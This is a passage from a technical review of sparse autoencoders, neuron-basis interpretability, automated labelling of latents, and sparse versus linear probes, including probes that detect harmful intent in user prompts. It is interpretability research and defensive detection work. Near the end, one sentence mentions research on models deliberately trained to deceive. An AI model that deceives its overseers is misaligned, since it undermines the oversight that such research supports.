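Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it because they expected abstract features to be common there, and because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP's hidden layer, so training takes less computation. A dictionary for one layer can miss a feature that the network builds up over several. Crosscoders address this by reading from and writing to several layers at once. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large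 scale it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The choice of training text matters because nothing in training leads an SAE to learn a direction that the model never uses on that text. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences in which the model has to predict who received something. SAEs trained on such sentences did nearly as well in causal tests as directions computed from labels. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had also tuned them less. Text close to the subject is probably better for a narrow question, while general text suits open-ended exploration.

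Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the more latents a dictionary tends to need before one of them represents it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so a fixed compute budget forces a trade-off between the two. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. However, the Gemma Scope paper warns that many of its latents probably overlap, and that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features.

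L0 has no known correct value. If it is too low, the SAE uses one latent for a combination of properties that should have separate latents. If it is too high, there is no longer any pressure towards sparsity, and the latents of a TopK SAE come to resemble principal components, which are active on nearly every input. With the sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues chose, their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance. They judged the setting by the training loss because they had noticed that latents tended to be interpretable when the loss was low, but they had little confidence that this was the best guide. Training at several values of L0, as Korznikov and colleagues did, at least shows whether a finding depends on the choice.

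### Three directions in a plane

Even an SAE with perfect directions can compute the wrong strengths. Take an activation space with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length 1 and point 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −½, and all three sum to zero. If the encoder uses the same three directions with no bias, then zⱼ = ReLU(dⱼ·x).

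If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2d₁. The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves latents of (2, 0, 0). These rebuild the activation exactly, even though the three features are in superposition in two dimensions.

If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂. Its dot product with d₁ is 1 − ½ = ½ because the second feature interferes with the first, and its dot product with d₂ is ½ for the same reason. The latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two latents are active, but the decoder rebuilds the activation at half its size.

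No choice of encoder weights can solve this. Suppose an encoder gives the first latent its correct strength of 1 for both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. The point halfway between these two activations is ½d₁, because d₂ + d₃ = −d₁. The encoder computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so if the result is 1 at both points, it is also 1 halfway between them, but the correct strength for ½d₁ is 0.5. TopK and JumpReLU don't help, since they either leave this 1 unchanged or replace it with 0.

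A search for the sparsest solution still recovers the true strengths, (1, 1, 0). Because the three directions add up to zero, the only other nonnegative strengths that rebuild d₁ + d₂ exactly come from adding the same positive amount to all three, as in (1.5, 1.5, 0.5). Those solutions have no zeros, so (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest.

### Solving each input afresh

Classical sparse coding performs this search separately for every activation. With the dictionary fixed, it looks for the strengths that minimise

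½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) begins with all strengths at zero. At each step it checks how much of the remaining error lies along each direction, adjusts the strengths accordingly, subtracts a little for the penalty and sets any negative result to zero:

zⱼ ← max(0, zⱼ + η[dⱼ·(x − x̂) − λ]),

where η is the step size. For the activation d₁ + d₂, with η = 1 and a negligible penalty, one step gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), exactly the output of the encoder above. But ISTA continues. Half of the activation is still missing, so the next step gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), the one after that (0.875, 0.875, 0), and the strengths approach (1, 1, 0). With λ = 0.01 they would stop at 0.98, so sparse coding suffers from shrinkage too. FISTA, a faster version, adds momentum by extrapolating from the last two steps.

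An SAE's encoder is in effect a learned shortcut for this search. It needs one pass per activation instead of many, but its accuracy depends on its training data. If two features never occurred together in training, the encoder may estimate their strengths wrongly when they later do. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. One argument for the shortcut is that the network's own next layer can only take weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinearity, so the network may be unable to use strengths that take an iterative search to recover. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers who made this argument did not test it.

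A search for the strengths also depends on having the right directions, which are harder to learn. FISTA recovered the strengths of synthetic features almost perfectly when Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it the true directions, at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. When they gave it the directions from a trained SAE, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the directions, worked well for up to about 500 features, but with 5,000 its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

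### When there is only one answer

When the dictionary is known, an activation can be rebuilt from at most one set of strengths with k or fewer nonzero entries if every set of 2k or fewer directions in the dictionary is linearly independent. Linear independence means that a weighted sum of the directions is zero only when all the weights are zero. If two different sets of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, rebuilt the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would rebuild zero, which linear independence rules out.

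The three directions in the plane meet this condition only for k = 1, because any two of them are independent but all three are not. With two features active, the strengths (1, 1, 0) produce the same activation as (0, 0, −1). Requiring nonnegative strengths rules out the second solution, but (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) still both give an activation of zero. If all three features can be equally active at once, no method can distinguish that state from one where all three are absent.

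Checking every group of 2k directions in a large dictionary is not feasible, so theorists rely on a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. Under this condition, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every set of strengths with at most 2k nonzero entries. Random directions almost always satisfy it if the space has at least about C·k·ln(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of features and C is a constant. For a million features with 100 active at once, that is about 920 dimensions if C is 1. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery began to work at a C of around 2, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions. Either figure fits within the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model, but a single linear map that reads all the features at once would need around 20,000. Shi and colleagues stress that this linear bound is for reading every feature accurately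 in every possible combination, so it does not rule out a good linear probe for one concept.

Classical results show that the activations determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if the features are sparse enough and occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Variety matters because if two features always appear together with equal strength, the data contain only their sum. A single latent for the sum then fits the data as well as two separate latents and gives a sparser code.

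Theoretical results on SAEs are mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that one SAE variant recovers the true features under a particular model of how activations arise. They also cite an analysis of the standard objective, in which recovery succeeds only under stringent sparsity conditions. Neither result establishes whether recovery succeeds in a real language model, whose features may be curved, strongly correlated or less sparse than the theorems require. In simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs could reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that had produced them.

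### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler method that finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. But it can return no more directions than the activations have dimensions, and perpendicular directions cannot match overlapping features. In the plane with three features, if each occurs alone, equally often and with the same range of strengths, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA returns an arbitrary perpendicular pair. The usual form of independent component analysis doesn't require perpendicular directions but has the same limit on their number.

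Clustering allows any number of groups. K-means, the most common method, assigns each activation to its nearest centre. This is equivalent to a dictionary in which exactly one latent is active at a time, always with strength 1. It works if each activation contains a single feature. When features combine, every combination needs its own centre, and there are more than 166 million ways to choose three features from 1,000. A dictionary that allows several latents to be active at once could represent all these combinations with 1,000 latents.

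### The dispute over neurons

Neurons are the simplest choice, since the network already has them. Researchers moved to learned dictionaries largely because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples of these neurons.

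One example came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which the output of a car detector appeared to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata reports that no later neurons used this combination, although researchers had assumed that they recovered the car from it. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version of the same size, retrained on the same data with newer architectural features. Across versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, and that larger networks divided these into particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would instead expect smaller networks to pack unrelated things together.

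For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can take large values of either sign, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many responses that seemed unrelated turned out to be extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one function and two, and on how many weak activations one counts.

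Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that far outweighed the others. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy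 whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish from text that activates a neuron with a narrow subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a neuron to have a single function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is part of both answers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

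The sparsity result looks weaker on a wider range of models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left intact a shared expert that processes every token in the model they studied. Counting it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Routing may also make neurons look cleaner. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together.

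Direct comparisons between MLP neurons and SAEs conflict. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. An earlier study that Shi and colleagues describe found that SAEs were sparser in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of that model's behaviour on grammatical agreement, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

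In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs more compression because it has fewer dimensions and carries information for many layers, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If this is right, dictionaries could still be needed even where MLP neurons are clean, because many SAEs, including those of Templeton and colleagues, decompose the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status.

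Neurons offer a partial decomposition of the residual stream, since each one adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the neuron's activation. Together, these vectors reproduce the MLPs' contribution exactly, without any training or choice of width. But they leave out what attention adds, and the largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 neurons to read for a single token, or about 4,600 per layer. An SAE typically describes an activation with dozens to a few hundred latents, but leaves part of it unexplained.

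The practical results so far are mixed. In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. It makes sense to examine the neurons before training a dictionary when the question is what an MLP computes. A learned dictionary is still the more direct way to get a short list of candidate features at one point in the residual stream.

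## Working out what each latent stands for

An SAE learns without labels, so the meaning of each latent "must be inferred post-hoc" (*SAGE*, 2025). Even a small dictionary has thousands of latents, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers have language models write most of the labels. This practice, called automated interpretation, goes back to work on neurons that OpenAI researchers published in 2023.

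### From examples to a label

The researcher runs the network on a large body of text, records where the latent activates and how strongly, and picks examples from across the range of activation strengths. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model receives up to ten passages with the latent's strongest activations and five from each quartile of its nonzero activations. It then writes one sentence describing what activates the latent.

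A second language model tests that description on articles that weren't used to write it. The model is given only the description and a passage, and predicts whether the latent fires there. The test uses up to 50 passages where the latent fires, 50 random passages where it is silent, and up to 50 harder passages where it is silent but a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. Qwen and Mistral both write descriptions, and each tests only the other's.

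This kind of test is called detection. In simulation, the second model predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In fuzzing, the second model receives passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, had the second model estimate how strongly the latent fires in each passage, then compared the resulting ranking of passages with the true one.

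### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A latent may fire where its label does not apply, or fail to fire where the label applies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score even though it also covers every other use of the word.

The invented counts below are for a similar latent with the label "stop", tested on 10,000 passages.

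| Passages | Label applies | Label does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires, 20 strongest | 20 | 0 |
| Latent fires, other 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Latent silent | 240 | 9,660 |

Someone who reads only the 20 strongest examples will find that the label fits all of them, but it fits only half of the weaker activations. The latent also doesn't fire on 240 of the 300 passages that contain "stop". Reading more strong examples can't reveal these misses, because the latent fires in every strong example.

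The label covers 60 of the 100 passages where the latent fires, or 60%. The latent fires in 60 of the 300 passages that the label covers, or 20%. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call the first share recall and the second precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. (For a probe, which predicts the label from the activation, the two terms swap places.)

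Testing the label on random silent passages does little to expose its low precision, because only 2.4% of silent passages contain "stop" and a sample of 50 would include about one. AUC is also insensitive to the problem. Predicting from the label alone gives an AUC of 0.79. A narrower label that covered the same 60 firing passages and no silent ones would raise precision from 20% to 100%, but AUC only to 0.80. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would rise from 0.30 to 0.75.

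Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for scoring labels by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation computed on unbiased samples. AUC failed, as did recall on its own.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to measure how often a latent fails to activate when it should, without using a label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

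The new passages seem to have been fair tests. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. But Tian and colleagues tested only about a fifth of the latents they sampled, because they excluded rare latents and those that did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. Absorption is one known cause of latents failing to activate on passages that resemble their real examples.

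### Labels that missed the point

Datasets with known classes offer another way to check a latent's label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks and a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the single latent that best separated the two classes, then had GPT-4o describe it from examples that activated it. Some of the descriptions had little to do with the classes the latent separated.

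| Class that the latent picked out | AUC | Automatic description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Places in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Places in the United Kingdom | 0.978 | professional roles, locations and organisations |
| Clickbait headlines | 0.967 | specific events, activities or items in particular settings |

The first description may have come from author lists full of Italian surnames. If so, it would be accurate about those examples but miss what they share with Florence and Naples. The AUC is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the latent ranks Italian places above other places. A latent could do that and still fire on things that are not Italian.

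Another latent, described as responding to "statistical or numerical data and measurements", appeared to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI-written texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

Even a well-described latent can miss examples that its description covers. One latent was described as representing mentions of living rooms, which fitted its task, and it identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

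### What the scores depend on

Researchers often use average label scores to compare dictionaries. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. On both language models, these factors together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

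Average scores were fairly stable, but the scores of individual latents were not. Under simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who wants to study a particular latent should therefore score it on several draws. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was the least reliable, and its scores changed even when the labels were only reworded.

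In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another weakness of fuzzing in data from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In passages where the latent fires, the software marks only the tokens with strong activations, but in silent passages it marks a fixed number of tokens, set by how many are active at all in the firing passages. On GPT-2, silent passages therefore had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in firing passages. Given the fixed number, a rule that counted marks without reading the labels reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

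This means that a score of 0.84 is, by itself, weak evidence of how good a label is. It doesn't show that the language models had been counting marks, or that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting barely changed. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without reading the label. Shuffling the labels, so that the scorer gets another latent's label, is also a useful control. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right label and 0.013 when it had the wrong one. Dictionaries with random directions are another control, and they can also score close to trained ones.

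An accurate label may still fit more than one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Some repetition is expected, because the latents came from many layers and the same property may well appear in several. But the experts also recorded differences in their notes that the labels left out. For example, they noted that one latent fired on plural nouns in algebra.

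As a remedy, McCann proposes comparing each latent with others that tend to fire on the same texts. A scorer sees two texts, one where only the first latent fires and one where only the other does, and uses the first latent's label to say which is which. A label that describes both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

### Weighting latents by how often they fire

A dictionary's average score usually counts every latent equally, which Smith and colleagues argue can be misleading. In their extreme example, the activations have N dimensions and the dictionary has M latents, where M is much larger than N. M − N of the latents each detect one bigram, a particular pair of adjacent tokens, and the other N reconstruct everything else in the activation.

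With N = 2,000 and M = 100,000, there are 98,000 bigram latents. If these score 1 and the remaining 2,000 score 0, the plain average is 0.98. Yet the 2,000 latents that nobody can interpret carry almost everything in the activations.

Their alternative weights each latent's score sᵢ by pᵢ, the share of tokens on which it fires:

weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

If each bigram latent fires on one token in 100,000 and each of the other 2,000 latents fires on every token, an average token activates 0.98 bigram latents and 2,000 uninterpretable ones. The weighted score is then about 0.0005, which is the share of interpretable latents someone would expect to find among those active on a token picked from ordinary text.

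The problem also occurs in real dictionaries, though less dramatically. Smith and colleagues found that latents that fired more often tended to have lower interpretability scores. They then changed the training penalty of a JumpReLU dictionary to discourage latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The new version showed no clear benefit on plain averages, but it often scored better than the standard one on weighted averages. They were still unsure whether it was better, because the frequent latents might have a meaning that nobody has worked out, or the penalty might just have split them into several less frequent latents that are equally hard to interpret.

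Weighting also has a drawback, because a latent for a rare but important subject hardly affects the result. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

### One meaning or several

Asking for a single label assumes that the latent has a single meaning. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) checks this by giving a language model the latent's examples and a reference label. It instructs the model to reject latents whose marked words have unrelated meanings, even when the surrounding texts look similar, and to be wary of vague labels such as "important words". SAGE does not assume a single meaning, and has an AI agent propose several explanations for a latent, test them on the SAE and revise them.

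In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measure how close a latent comes to having a single meaning, without using labels. For every image, they list the latents that are active above their usual level. They then take pairs of images that activate a given latent. For each pair, they divide the number of latents the two images share by the number active in either. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of five, so the pair scores 0.6. The latent's score is the average over many pairs.

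The idea is that a latent for bird wings should keep appearing with similar sets of other latents, while one that responds to both islands and musical instruments should not. In one of the three image models tested, the score agreed closely with an older measure that compares the images through a separate network. In all three, removing the latent most relevant to a class tended to reduce a probe's accuracy on that class more when the dictionary's average score was high.

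However, a latent with one clear meaning could still score poorly if it responds to dissimilar images. A latent for the colour red, for example, could respond to tomatoes, fire engines and sunsets. The evidence also comes only from images, so it is uncertain how well the measure would work on text.

When no label fits a latent, the problem may be in the dictionary. *DECODE* (2026) distinguishes poorly explained latents from latents whose examples have no coherent pattern, and from pairs of latents that split one concept without a clear boundary. Rewording the explanation can help only with the poorly explained latents.

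### Naming as delayed supervision

Researchers bring human concepts back in after training, when they name the latents. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) make this step unusually explicit in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an SAE on CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, and compared each latent's decoder direction with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words. They named each latent after the word with the highest cosine similarity.

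This procedure always returns a word, even when none on the list is suitable. Rao and colleagues found that names were less accurate when the similarity was low, and they expect a larger vocabulary to help. A language model that writes labels has no fixed list, but its training and instructions still influence which patterns it detects and how it describes them. *DECODE* points out that different models often give contradictory explanations of the same latent.

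People still have to choose the concepts when they use a dictionary, but they choose later than they would with a probe, whose concept is set before training. They make the choice when they read a latent's examples and decide what the examples have in common. The delay is useful because people can recognise a pattern they would never have thought to list. It also means that the name's accuracy needs testing, much as a probe's does.

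One reply to the evidence of bad labels is that they are easy to fix, because a label is not part of the SAE and can be replaced without changing any weights. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia had labelled as detecting third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent, and the new explanation was that it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Wrong labels in a probe's training data, however, affect the direction the probe learns, so correcting them means fitting the probe again, although this takes little computation for a linear probe.

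*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases in which a model trained to describe latents seemed to have described them incorrectly. In 43.5% of these cases the original label was wrong, and only about 27% were real mistakes by the model. But correcting a label doesn't change when the latent fires. A better label would describe the living-room latent as detecting the phrase only in English, and the researcher would still need another latent, or a probe, to detect it in French.

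## Detecting a known concept with probes and with dictionaries

With labelled examples of a concept, a researcher can train a probe on the activations, or use the same labels to select relevant latents from an existing dictionary and train a classifier on those. Comparing the two methods is one of the few objective tests of a dictionary, because the labels give correct answers that don't depend on how anyone interprets a latent.

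### Sparse probing

Sparse probing means fitting a probe on only the few latents, or neurons, that best separate the labelled classes. Kantamneni and colleagues began by running the model on each labelled text and taking the activation at the last token. The SAE's encoder converted this activation into latents, most of them zero. For each latent i, they then calculated how far its average on the positive examples was from its average on the negative ones:

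Δᵢ = |mean of fᵢ(x) over positives − mean of fᵢ(x) over negatives|.

They kept the k latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to those k numbers, with an L1 penalty on the weights.

Suppose latent A averages 2.0 on positives and 0.1 on negatives, latent B averages 0.5 and 0.4, and latent C averages 0 and 1.5. The absolute differences are 1.9, 0.1 and 1.5, so with k = 2 the probe uses A and C. It gives A a positive weight and C a negative one, because C fires only on negatives.

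This ranking favours latents with large activations. A latent that fires at 0.3 on every positive example and never on a negative one would rank behind A and C, even though it would separate the classes perfectly. Smith and colleagues also tried selecting the latents with an L1-penalised regression and got similar results, so the ranking rule probably does not determine the outcome.

There was good reason to expect sparse probes to do well. A probe on 16 latents fits 17 parameters, while a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's 3,584-dimensional activations fits 3,585. If the latents match concepts the model uses, restricting the probe to a few of them should reduce overfitting. The benefit should be greatest when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differ from the training data.

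### Adding sparse probes to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. The baselines were five ordinary methods trained on the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, an ensemble of decision trees and an MLP.

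Picking the sparse probe that does best on the test data can bias such a comparison, because with many SAEs and many values of k to choose from, that probe may have done best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data, and they measured how that method did on separate test data. They compared the results with and without sparse probes among the methods the practitioner could choose from.

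Adding a method to the candidates can make the results worse. If the best ordinary method has an AUC of 0.93 in validation and 0.92 in the test, and a sparse probe has 0.94 and 0.90, a practitioner who chooses by validation AUC will switch to the sparse probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. A helpful constraint matters least when data are ample, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the tasks harder. They cut the training set from 1,024 examples to as few as two, and in separate experiments varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Sparse probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting, although the practitioner chose them for as many as 40 datasets.

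They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data with the same errors would not reliably identify the best method, so in this test they compared logistic regression directly with a sparse probe on 128 latents. The sparse probe again had no overall advantage.

The fourth difficulty was distribution shift. For eight tasks, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. Logistic regression usually generalised better than a sparse probe. The sparse probes may have relied on irrelevant latents, so Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. Even relevant latents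 could fail on the new data, as the English-only "living room" latent did, and this was a larger problem.

Sparse probes did better when they used more latents and when the SAE had a higher L0, but the SAE's width hardly mattered. Across eight SAE designs, newer ones did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tried a modified training objective on a smaller model and found no gain on the same 113 tasks for probes using one, two or five latents.

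### An advantage that depended on pooling

Earlier evidence had been more favourable to dictionaries. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic on recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt as input. These classifiers did as well as or slightly better than classifiers on raw activations when tested on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people.

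The classifier on SAE latents had its clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters, where its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The SAE had been trained on extra biology text, which helped on most of the test sets.

Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations in the same way, taking the maximum of each coordinate over the prompt. This puts raw activations at a disadvantage because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pooled vector is (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees loses no information, but it turns the activations into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The pooled vector is then (0.71, 0.71), which is the second token's activation, so the first token has no effect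 on it. A latent's maximum is more meaningful because it measures how strongly one particular detector fired anywhere in the prompt.

Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on a sample of their datasets. Sparse probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token, and on 19.6% when the sparse probes could take maxima over all tokens while the baselines still read only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues then added attention-pooled probes to the baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the sparse probes and the baselines. Sparse probes then won on 8.7% of datasets.

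More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from giving only one kind of classifier a good way to combine tokens. Bricken and colleagues had themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds.

They also found that a classifier trained only on the SAE's residual, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, did about as well as one trained on the latents. They tentatively attributed this to shrinkage. If every latent is a little too weak, some of each direction stays in the residual. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the residual classifier's predictions closed the gap.

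### Harmful intent in user prompts

Smith and colleagues chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt to a chat model has a harmful purpose. The label depends on the user's intent, not on whether the model complies. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different collections, which used disguises that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts were harmful but looked innocent, while others contained alarming text but made harmless requests.

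Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do better here. A classifier can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: noise, which does not recur even in similar data; spurious correlations, which hold in similar data but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds in both. With thousands of examples, noise is a minor problem. The researchers thought that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

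Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the sparse probes. On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, it had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it well and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Because the linear probe was almost perfect, a sparse probe had almost no room to do better.

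The SAEs might have done badly because they were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary web text rather than real chat. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on conversations that included the model's own replies, which closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference.

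To test whether the SAE discarded relevant information, they trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the shifted data, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. A reconstruction can therefore seem almost lossless on familiar data and still lack information that a probe needs on shifted data.

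Smith and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not allow a good sparse probe. It may be such a combination, but of concepts that the SAE learned only in a distorted form. Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with others. Finally, the dictionary may represent spurious patterns as clearly as the true signal, so training a sparse probe would not favor the signal.

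They suspected a mixture of these explanations. The loss in reconstruction supports the idea that some directions are missing, and the gain from chat data suggests that better training can supply part of what the dictionary lacks. The last explanation is less likely here, because they had already used latents to find and remove misleading formatting differences from the training data. By guiding this cleanup, the SAE probably improved the linear probe's score too.

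The experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They turned to comparing models before and after further training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should have been easier to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

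### Starting from a latent's own label

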